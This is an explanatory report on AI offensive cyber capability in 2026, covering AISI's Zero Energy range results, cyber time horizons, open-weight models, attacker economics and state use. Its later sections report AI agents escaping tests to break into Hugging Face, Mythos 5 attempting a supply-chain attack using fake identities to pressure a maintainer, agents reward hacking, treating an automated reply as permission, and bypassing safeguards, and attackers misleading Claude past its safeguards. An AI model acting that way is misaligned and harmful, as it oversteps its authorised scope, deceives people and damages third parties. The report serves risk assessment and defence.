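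The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but its true success rate could be lower. If the rate were 78%, the model would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. Even 78% would be far above any rate AISI had seen in the spring on The Last Ones, which is much easier.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is consistent with small failure rates compounding over the many steps of a long attack. In separate tests in September, Irregular gave models individual network-attack tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% against 100% for GPT-6 Astra. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The two tests used different tasks, so compounding may not explain the whole gap. AISI also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

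The two Astra models also carried out original security research, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They formed hypotheses about the network's protections, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. A company that has removed every known weak point is well protected against an attacker who relies on known methods, but less so against one who can invent new ones. OpenAI rates these models "Critical". One way for a model to meet OpenAI's definition of that level is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI considers Zero Energy evidence that the models can do this.

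AISI spent five months building the range and expected it to remain difficult for much longer. Some news coverage compared those five months with the model's five-hour run, as if the model had done five months of human work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. A fair comparison would be with the time human attackers take on the same network.

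The cost of running the model would hardly limit a criminal group. Even if only one run in 50 worked against real companies, and failed runs cost as much as successful ones, each success would cost about $8,400 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price per run, or about 5% of the median ransomware payment in FinCEN's data. This estimate leaves out the cost of choosing targets, getting a first foothold, collecting a ransom and, above all, obtaining a model this capable that will carry out attacks.

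### What Zero Energy left out

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI says it later launched with tighter safeguards. The results therefore apply to someone who has got around the safeguards or has approved access to a less restricted version. An ordinary user of the public model should get much less help.

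A configuration mistake also gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. AISI says they effectively started with a foothold in the network. So Zero Energy is good evidence that the models can take over a network from the inside, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from the outside. AISI plans to test these two abilities separately in the next version of the range.

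The largest gap is probably that Zero Energy had no security team, human or AI, to watch for intruders and respond to them, though its computers had automated protection. A response team could change the results a great deal, because each step of a long attack gives defenders another chance to stop it. If an agent never fails at any of 32 steps, but each step carries a 2% risk that somebody notices and stops the attack, the agent finishes 52% of its attacks. If the risk is 5% per step, it finishes only 19%.

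Other differences from real networks could have made the attack easier or harder. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment, so attackers have fewer ways in but also less to search. The attack was easier because AISI had to turn off one group of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, and because the systems had no patches from September 2026 or later. The agents also had no internet access or human guidance, which made it harder.

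AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could all improve the results. That reasonably describes what the models can do on this range, but a competent security team at a real company could bring the success rate well below 12 out of 12.

### The NCSC's response

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, had helped to review the range's design. It responded to AISI's announcement the same day with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). As quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks. It is most concerned about organisations that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a basic government-backed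 security standard, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It also warns against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

The NCSC doesn't give the proportion, which an estimate of losses would need. A network that fails a basic standard is probably closer to The Last Ones than to Zero Energy, and models could already take over The Last Ones in April. For companies with such networks, the December results mainly mean that attacks have become more reliable and cheaper. The change is larger for companies with good security, because they could previously assume that an AI agent would get stuck. The NCSC says any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date.

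The NCSC also expects that defenders could detect such attacks. In March, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, it described the attacks of the models available then as noisy and fairly easy to detect. Irregular's September tests provide some support for this view. GPT-6 Astra was clearly better at attacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored 52% on tasks that involve evading detection, only one point more than Sol.

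How much detection helps depends on how quickly people act. The Equifax intrusion lasted about 76 days, but an agent that needs 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, could start at 6 p.m. on a Friday and finish before 9:30 the next morning. An alert that nobody reads until Monday would help the investigation but come too late to stop the attack. Many small companies have no security staff, so even an easily detected attack may go unnoticed there.

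### Cyber time horizons

Each range tests ability at one level of difficulty. To measure how fast ability is growing, AISI also estimates a model's cyber time horizon, which is the length of security task the model can complete at a given success rate, mainly 80%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take.

One test of AI models uses self-contained tasks that each involve finding and exploiting a weakness. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert, which was measured for more than a third of the tasks and estimated by experts for the rest. A model's results on all the tasks are used to calculate the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

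In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. The growth over a year follows from the doubling time:

**growth per year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)**

A doubling time of 8 months means growth of about 2.8 times a year, and a doubling time of 4.7 months means about 5.9 times. After two years, a horizon of 16 minutes would reach about two hours at the slower rate and about nine hours at the faster one.

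The February estimate doesn't depend much on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. AISI also used results from METR, a non-profit research organisation that tests AI models, to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks. But every version of the February estimate uses the same small set of security tasks, and AISI does not present the trend as a forecast.

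Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI can't estimate a model's 80% horizon without tasks the model sometimes fails, and it had almost none left. It could tell that both models were above the trend, but not by how much.

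The token limit also lowers the measured horizons. AISI keeps the limit so that new models are tested under the same conditions as old ones, but recent models gain the most from extra tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and Irregular, reports that larger token budgets led to higher success rates. So the horizons are better for comparing models than for judging what a well-funded attacker could do.

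In May, AISI could not tell whether the two models represented a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. A one-off jump is now less likely, because models released in September and November solved Zero Energy, a range significantly harder than the earlier ones. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards in 2026 and sees no sign of a slowdown. But AISI can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is, so the result doesn't provide a new doubling time.

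Human working time is only a rough measure of difficulty. AISI's research paper puts The Last Ones at 14 hours of expert work, while its April evaluation of Mythos Preview puts the same range at 20. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that difference equals almost two and a half months of progress.

### Why longer horizons don't translate directly into losses

Losses from cyberattacks won't necessarily grow 5.9 times in a year if time horizons do. In the four-factor formula, an agent's skill mainly affects the probability of success, which also depends on how difficult the targets are. Suppose half of a criminal group's targets would take an expert 2 hours to break into and the other half would take 20. Raising the horizon from 5 hours to 10 would make little difference, because the easy targets were already within reach and the hard ones still wouldn't be. The next doubling, to 20 hours, could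 nearly double the number of successful attacks. Losses could therefore stay flat for a while and then jump, even if ability grew at a steady rate.

An agent that succeeds at 80% of separate tasks would also complete five such tasks in a row about 33% of the time, with one try at each. AISI's tasks contain a weakness to find and have no defenders, whereas a real target may have no usable weakness or may have staff who shut the agent out.

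The other factors, such as how many people will use the model for crime and what a day of downtime costs the victim, can change independently of the horizon. A longer horizon also benefits different attackers in different ways. A group that already employs people who can carry out a 20-hour intrusion would gain few new targets from an agent with the same ability, but it could run many more attacks at once and pay much less for each.

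## Who could attack more often with AI's help?

AI could increase the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, which are the first two factors of the loss formula. The size of each increase depends on what keeps people from attacking more often today, which differs for novices, criminal groups and governments.

| Attackers | What limits them now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
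| Novices | Lack of skill, no way to launder money, fear of arrest | Supply much of the missing skill |
| Criminal groups | Skilled labour, cashing out, pressure from police | Do much of the skilled labour |
| States | Expert staff, number of targets worth attacking, fear of exposure or retaliation | Let the same staff run more operations |

AI does much less about arrest and money laundering.

### Novices

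*Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI* (NCSC, January 2024) predicted that AI would lower the barrier to entry for novice criminals, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists, who attack for a political cause. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025) argued that AI can turn "rare expertise into commodity capabilities" and give average criminals an outsized advantage. Its examples show what hackers and researchers had done with AI, but not how much worse the same people would have done without it.

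*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants of varying skill tried to complete security challenges. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws, and together made up three complete attacks.

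Access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed an attack. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among participants with a technical background. Among people who completed an attack, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences in speed were not statistically significant either, and the people who finished may not be typical of their group.

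A trial of this size can easily miss an effect that matters. Suppose it had included 40 novices with AI and 40 without, and the completion rate had risen from 20% to 38%. The 95% confidence interval would run from a drop of about 1 percentage point to a gain of about 37. The result would be consistent both with AI having no effect and with AI nearly tripling the share of novices who succeed.

AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people some basic skills and the motivation to keep going, without making them better at every later step. More people might therefore start attacks without many more finishing them. The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Of those with AI, half had a request refused, and a fifth needed three or more follow-ups after a refusal.

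A contest run by Hack The Box, which sells security training, suggests a different answer about who gains. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day competition with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from agents, while less-skilled teams did worse with them. But the teams probably chose whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. RAND's random assignment makes its comparison more trustworthy, though its estimates are imprecise.

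The larger problem with both results is their age. All the models that Aguirre and colleagues name came out before Mythos Preview, the first model to complete an AISI range. A novice needs much less skill to give an agent a goal and wait than to understand a model's advice and carry it out. RAND's follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), compared AI agents with human participants and concluded that simple test settings are now too easy for the agents and that future tests probably need active defenders. So the earlier trial probably understates what a novice could do with a late-2026 agent, provided that the novice can get one that lacks working safeguards.

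### The open-weight lag

The easiest way to get such an agent would be to download the model behind it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files, run the model, remove its safeguards and pass on copies, so its developer cannot withdraw it or control its use. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and improve its safeguards.

Open models have so far been weaker than the best closed ones. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the gap by matching each open model with closed models of similar ability and comparing their release dates. It tested the models on 70 separate security tasks and several cyber ranges, including The Last Ones.

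| Open-weight model | Test | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. This estimate fits GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two, better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also did little to get the best out of the open models, so the real lag could be slightly shorter.

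If cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model that is 4 to 7 months behind the best one can handle tasks only about 36% to 55% as long. But an attacker doesn't need the best model. An open model that can take over a weakly defended network is just as dangerous to that network even if closed models can take over better-defended ones.

Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put an open model of similar ability between August and November. That fits the August report that breaking into weakly defended networks was no longer limited to a few closed models. The same lag would put an open equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, between January and April 2027. These dates are extrapolations, and AISI warns that its results can't be used to predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

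Running an open model can also cost very little. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on a range costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, notes that the most powerful AI abilities increasingly need a lot of computation, which could limit attackers, but argues that this could instead favour them because they can spend their money on one part of a network while defenders have to cover all of it. At $46 a run, any established criminal group could afford to focus its spending in this way.

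### Restricting access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic has shared Mythos Preview only with the organisations in Project Glasswing. The main argument for this restriction is that defenders can use a model criminals don't have to find and fix flaws in their own software, though this head start lasts only until an equally good open model appears. Restriction also lets the developer change its mind later, which it can't do after publishing a model's files.

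Safeguards on a public model offer some of the same protection. OpenAI's filters blocked GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, and refusals slowed people down in the RAND trial. Anthropic has since taken a mixed approach, with Claude Fable 5 as the public, more heavily safeguarded version of Mythos 5. Protection for Fable 5 depends on whether its safeguards work, because Anthropic no longer controls who can use the underlying model.

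One argument against restricting the most capable models is that attackers can use weaker ones. Booz Allen's *The offensive frontier* reports that only 1 of the 18 models it tested could carry out a whole attack, but many of the others could already find flaws, create exploits and break into systems. A criminal who can do the remaining steps by hand doesn't need the model that can do them all. The paper adds that the software connecting a model to its tools can greatly increase what the model can do. Booz Allen sells cyber services and argues for more American investment in AI for both attack and defence, so its warning also serves its business.

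Restriction also shuts out defenders. A list of 200 organisations leaves out nearly every hospital, small software firm and local government, and it lets a private company decide who gets protection first. In July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, asked for "clear and transparent conditions" of access to the most advanced systems and planned a European scheme to give defenders access. Organisations without access can still benefit when large software makers use these systems to fix their products, but only once they install the fixes. Those fixes don't help with software that a company wrote for itself.

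Both sides can accept that restricting access to a model delays misuse but doesn't prevent it for good. If wide access would add $10 million a month to losses, keeping the model closed for six months saves at most $60 million over that period. Any benefit after that comes from flaws that defenders fixed in the meantime. Mythos Preview could find thousands of serious flaws that nobody had fixed, so giving defenders a head start of a few months was probably worthwhile. The case for restriction is weaker when an equally capable model is already public, or when the defenders with access can't act on what they find.

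### A spying campaign and an attack on the Commission

State-backed attackers have already used AI, without waiting for open models to catch up. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack companies and government agencies. The group tried to get into about 30 targets, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The attackers had misled Claude about the purpose of the work. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reports that they breached only a small number of the targets.

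If people had to do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. But Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. If checking took up another 10% of the original workload, the increase would be between about 3.3 and 5 times. These estimates assume that the share of the operation Claude carried out equals the share of working hours it saved. The increase would be smaller if the steps left to people were the slowest ones.

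Anthropic could see this campaign because the attackers used its model. It later analysed 832 cases of misuse and found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. It also found it harder to tell dangerous actors from minor ones, because AI can link many parts of an attack together and a sophisticated attack no longer means the attacker is skilled. Anthropic included only cases it had enough detail to assess thoroughly, so they don't show how common such use is. They also don't cover anyone using an open model on a private computer.

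Criminals also use AI for some of the business side of their work. Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to break into networks, choose which data to steal, decide how much money to demand and write the extortion emails. Adkins and colleagues cite this as an example of AI automating the whole process.

The attack on the European Commission in October 2026 involved a publicly available AI tool. Commission staff detected it on 22 October, and the Commission confirmed it on 19 November, after press reports. Martin (2026) writes in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that the attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. According to ABC News' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026), the Commission's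 spokesperson would not confirm those details but said the Commission had taken several applications offline. At least some of the disruption therefore came from the Commission's precautions and not from damage done by the attackers.

At first the Commission found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole, and it knew of no ransom demand. *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the Commission later found the attack had exposed the names and email addresses of people who used EU Academy, its online training site. The incident shows that attackers can disrupt a major institution with a tool that anyone can get. The Commission has not said who the attackers were or what they wanted, so they could have been novices, criminals or a state.

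The FBI had warned the week before that both criminals and state-backed groups were using the same tool. It said that in some intrusions, attackers had gone from first targeting a victim to having privileged access in under three hours. The tool came out in July and runs on commercial AI models, so those models' safeguards have evidently failed to stop this kind of use. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to separate a public version of a model from a restricted one by safeguards alone.

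### The NCSC's outlook to 2028

The NCSC looks ahead to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* and in its annual review of November 2026. In a chapter of the review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC says AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. "Highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80% to 90% on the scale that British intelligence assessors use.

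The NCSC considers China the state best placed to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure, such as power and water services, and thinks it highly likely that China intends to. The agency also expects China, Russia and other states to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by 2028 (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). States might gain most from AI because, according to an earlier NCSC assessment of the period to 2027, only the most capable states could use its full potential, while other groups would reuse commercial and open models.

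For those other groups, AI mostly increases the volume of attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen this rise since September. In late November, the agency's view was that agents are quick, search exhaustively and cost little to run, and that cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial models reduce the cost further. It added that the weaknesses under attack were not new, that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that the attackers' activity was still noisy.

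This suggests that an average criminal group may gain more attempts than a state does, even if the state can achieve more with each extra bit of help per attempt. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that NCSC chief executive Richard Horne attributes about three-quarters of attacks on UK infrastructure to hostile states. State attacks affect losses differently from criminal ones because many aim at spying or sabotage. Even a large increase in them might produce few ransoms or thefts, while one successful attack on a power grid could be extremely expensive. North Korea is an exception, since it has a financial reason to attack as often as it can.

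The NCSC also thinks attackers are highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). A single attack would make that forecast correct, so we can infer little from it about how many there will be.

### Do cheaper attempts mean proportionally more attacks?

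How much more often criminals could attack with AI's help depends on how much time they spend on work that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose a ransomware group spends 100 hours on each attack, with 60 on technical work and 40 on choosing the victim, negotiating and moving the money. If AI does 90% of the technical work, an attack takes 46 hours and the group can carry out about 2.2 times as many. Even if AI did all the technical work, the group could carry out only 2.5 times as many. If AI does 90% of the technical work and also halves the other 40 hours, as the extortion case from 2025 suggests it might, an attack takes 26 hours and the group can carry out almost four times as many.

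Cashing out may be harder to speed up. A group whose money launderers can handle ten ransoms a month gains little from an eleventh. It could recruit more launderers, but each one takes a share of the money and could lead the police to the rest of the group. Someone with no criminal contacts would struggle to find even one launderer, which is one reason why a novice with an excellent AI agent may never become a successful extortionist. A novice who wants attention or revenge doesn't need to cash out, and can still leave a victim with a large repair bill.

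Lower costs also change which victims are worth attacking. A criminal who cares only about money will make an attempt if:

**probability of success × expected payment > cost of the attempt + expected cost of punishment**

In an invented example, an attempted attack costs $2,000 and works 2% of the time, and the criminal treats the risk of punishment as another $1,000 per attempt. An attempt is then worthwhile only if the victim of a successful attack is likely to pay at least $150,000. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $200, the total falls from $3,000 to $1,200 and the minimum payment falls to $60,000. The minimum falls only 2.5-fold, even though the attempt costs a tenth as much, because the risk of punishment hasn't changed. For a criminal who doesn't fear arrest, perhaps because the local police don't pursue attacks on foreigners, the minimum falls tenfold, from $100,000 to $10,000.

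Small companies far outnumber large ones, so lowering the minimum size of company worth attacking could increase attempts more than proportionally. But the new victims would usually have less to lose, so the average damage per successful attack would fall. Multiplying today's average by the new number of successful attacks would therefore overstate the total damage.

Attackers can also run short of suitable victims. Suppose 1,000 companies have a weakness that an agent can exploit, and criminals choose among them at random. With 500 attacks they would hit about 394 different companies, and with 5,000 attacks about 993. Ten times as many attacks would reach only 2.5 times as many victims. The additional attacks would mostly hit the same companies again, and a company that has just paid one ransom and rebuilt its systems is a poor prospect for another. New flaws and newly exposed systems would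 create more potential victims, so the limit depends partly on how quickly companies fix existing weaknesses.

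## What happens when an AI agent attacks without being told to?

AI agents have also attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack. In most of these cases, someone had told the agent to break into a simulated target, and it went on to attack a real one.

When people misuse AI, they want the harm and use the AI to help cause it. Snape (2026), in *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn*, describes a campaign called JADEPUFFER in which an agent did everything from exploring the network to extortion, but this was still misuse because a person had picked the target. An unsanctioned attack is unintended, like an ordinary software fault such as a bad update that crashes computers. But unlike a faulty program, an agent may well look for another way in when something blocks it.

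In the known cases, the agent was trying to complete a task, found the intended route difficult or blocked, and took one that nobody had approved. Researchers call this reward hacking when the agent does it to get a good score in training or testing. It can happen even when the task doesn't involve hacking. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run in May 2026 had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach, and it tried unsuccessfully to break into an internal OpenAI service to get them.

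### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym with their usual safeguards reduced. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The agents got out of their test environment and onto the public internet. They inferred that the company Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for public use, might have solutions to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym.

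The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator-level control of one connected group of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords and keys for internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the agents accessed a limited set of internal datasets, but that there was no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. An agent did change code in a private repository and propose the change, but the changed code never went into use.

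The agents also used login details that somebody had left publicly readable to get into four accounts on four other services. They stored data in one account and routed traffic through another. OpenAI found no evidence of wider damage to those services.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI to unexpected agent activity in an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
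| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service and shuts it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data |
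| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts another investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, using an AI system that sorts security alerts. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to link it to its own agents. Even then, the alert of 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that some earlier signals could have led to a faster response. The delay is worrying because OpenAI had more information about the agents than any outsider, and most companies that use agents have smaller security teams.

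### What the attack cost

Hugging Face had to close the flaws, rebuild the affected servers and replace its credentials. It hired outside investigators, reported the attack to the police and advised users to replace their access keys. Its staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to do in hours what would usually take days. A victim without the equipment or staff to run such a model might have faced higher costs.

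The attack also disrupted OpenAI's own work. The company rebuilt parts of its research systems, disabled ExploitGym and stopped all training and use of the research model. It accepted that stricter controls would slow its research.

Hugging Face's disclosure gives no figure for any of this. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) says this and similar incidents caused no reported damage, but they must still have cost something. As an invented example, if 20 employees and consultants spent ten working days on the response at $1,500 a day each, the bill would be $300,000. The true figure could be several times higher or lower.

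ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences. This is the one large sum in the public discussion, and it is a request, not a loss.

Official records could easily miss incidents like this one. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to report certain AI incidents, including those that cause $100 million in damage. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that this requirement would apply only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began in a structured test, so the bill might not have required a report.

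### Similar incidents

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI found that agents in one of its own tests had attacked real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are less informative than they look, because a single agent took most of the actions in one long effort, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind.

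In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people or programs rely on. It proposed the code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI discovered the activity three days after it began and contained it within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm but judged that harm had sometimes been narrowly avoided.

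AISI had given the agents internet access for downloading tools, so they had not escaped from anything. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution. These faults are only part of the explanation, because agents also went beyond what was permitted in some runs where they had everything they needed.

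An incident at the testing company Irregular was closer to an ordinary mistake. OpenAI (2026) explained in August that Irregular had told OpenAI's models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The test's fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the test. It used a basic flaw and login details that it found during the attack. Irregular reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same test environment.

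Claims Journal reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that agents had left their test environments and attacked companies. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that some of the July attempts to hack outside systems succeeded.

Agents also targeted government websites, mostly for information that was already public. *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) names the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education as targets during OpenAI's testing. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examined two public archives of web activity and found two crude hacking attempts, both of which failed, and no case where an agent reached private information. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly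 scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company Asymmetric Security traced OpenAI agents' activity to 55 websites between March and September, including those of the FBI and the Mayo Clinic. Most of the data the agents collected there was also public.

Basic security weaknesses contributed to many of these attacks. Exposed credentials helped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the model in Irregular's test found login details on the site it attacked, and in AISI's test GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access key that another agent had left in public view. The Hugging Face attack is the clearest case among these attacks of agents also using zero-days against the victim. Ordinary precautions, such as keeping passwords out of public files and checking code from strangers, would probably have stopped several of the other attacks.

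### AISI's simulations

The incidents don't show how often agents behave this way, because each happened under unusual conditions and people noticed them only afterwards. AISI therefore tested for it in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), using an AI model to write 100 scenarios and running each one five times. In a typical scenario, the agent had to break into a named target, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Another AI model simulated the outside world, so the agent's actions had no real effect.

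GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from a smaller set of scenarios. Some runs ended while the agent was still trying to create a fake account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

Clearer instructions made a large difference. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of bounds and added one sentence telling it that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports the results of another AISI comparison, in which the instructions explicitly prohibited internet access.

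| Limit that AISI added | Unsanctioned activity without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Anything not listed is out of scope (ten worst scenarios) | 26 of 50 runs (52%) | 4 of 49 (8%) |
| No internet access | 60 of 499 runs (12%) | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |

Stating limits takes almost no effort, so every company that uses agents should do it. But a rate of 0.4% would still mean 4,000 incidents in a million equally difficult tasks.

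Asking for permission was a weak safeguard. In the ten worst scenarios, Astra asked the operator about a specific action in 82% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra always received the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated that reply as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was automated.

OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. Gooding reports that in one of them Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, and OpenAI concludes that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions overall. Both sets of results could be right if Astra is better than Sol at respecting clear limits but more likely to overstep unclear ones. In AISI's test, Astra sometimes justified an attack by reasoning that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, which offers some support for this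 explanation.

The main weakness of AISI's test is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. If it attacked because it thought nobody real would suffer, the 29% overstates how often it would attack on the real internet. This is only partly reassuring, because models have mistaken real systems for simulated ones before taking unauthorised actions. AISI had also switched off OpenAI's filters, which would probably have blocked much of the activity. And because the maintainer was simulated, the test can't show how often a real one would accept the code, or what damage would follow.

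A simulation of everyday work gives much lower rates. OpenAI ran Astra on 54,218 of its internal coding tasks, and its monitoring raised 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, or about one for every 1,600 tasks. Sol received 73 flags. The flagged behaviour included using a credential to read private messages and bypassing a safeguard, which are less serious than attacking another company. This rate is probably more useful than AISI's for estimating losses, because few ordinary tasks resemble a hacking challenge that the agent has already failed several times.

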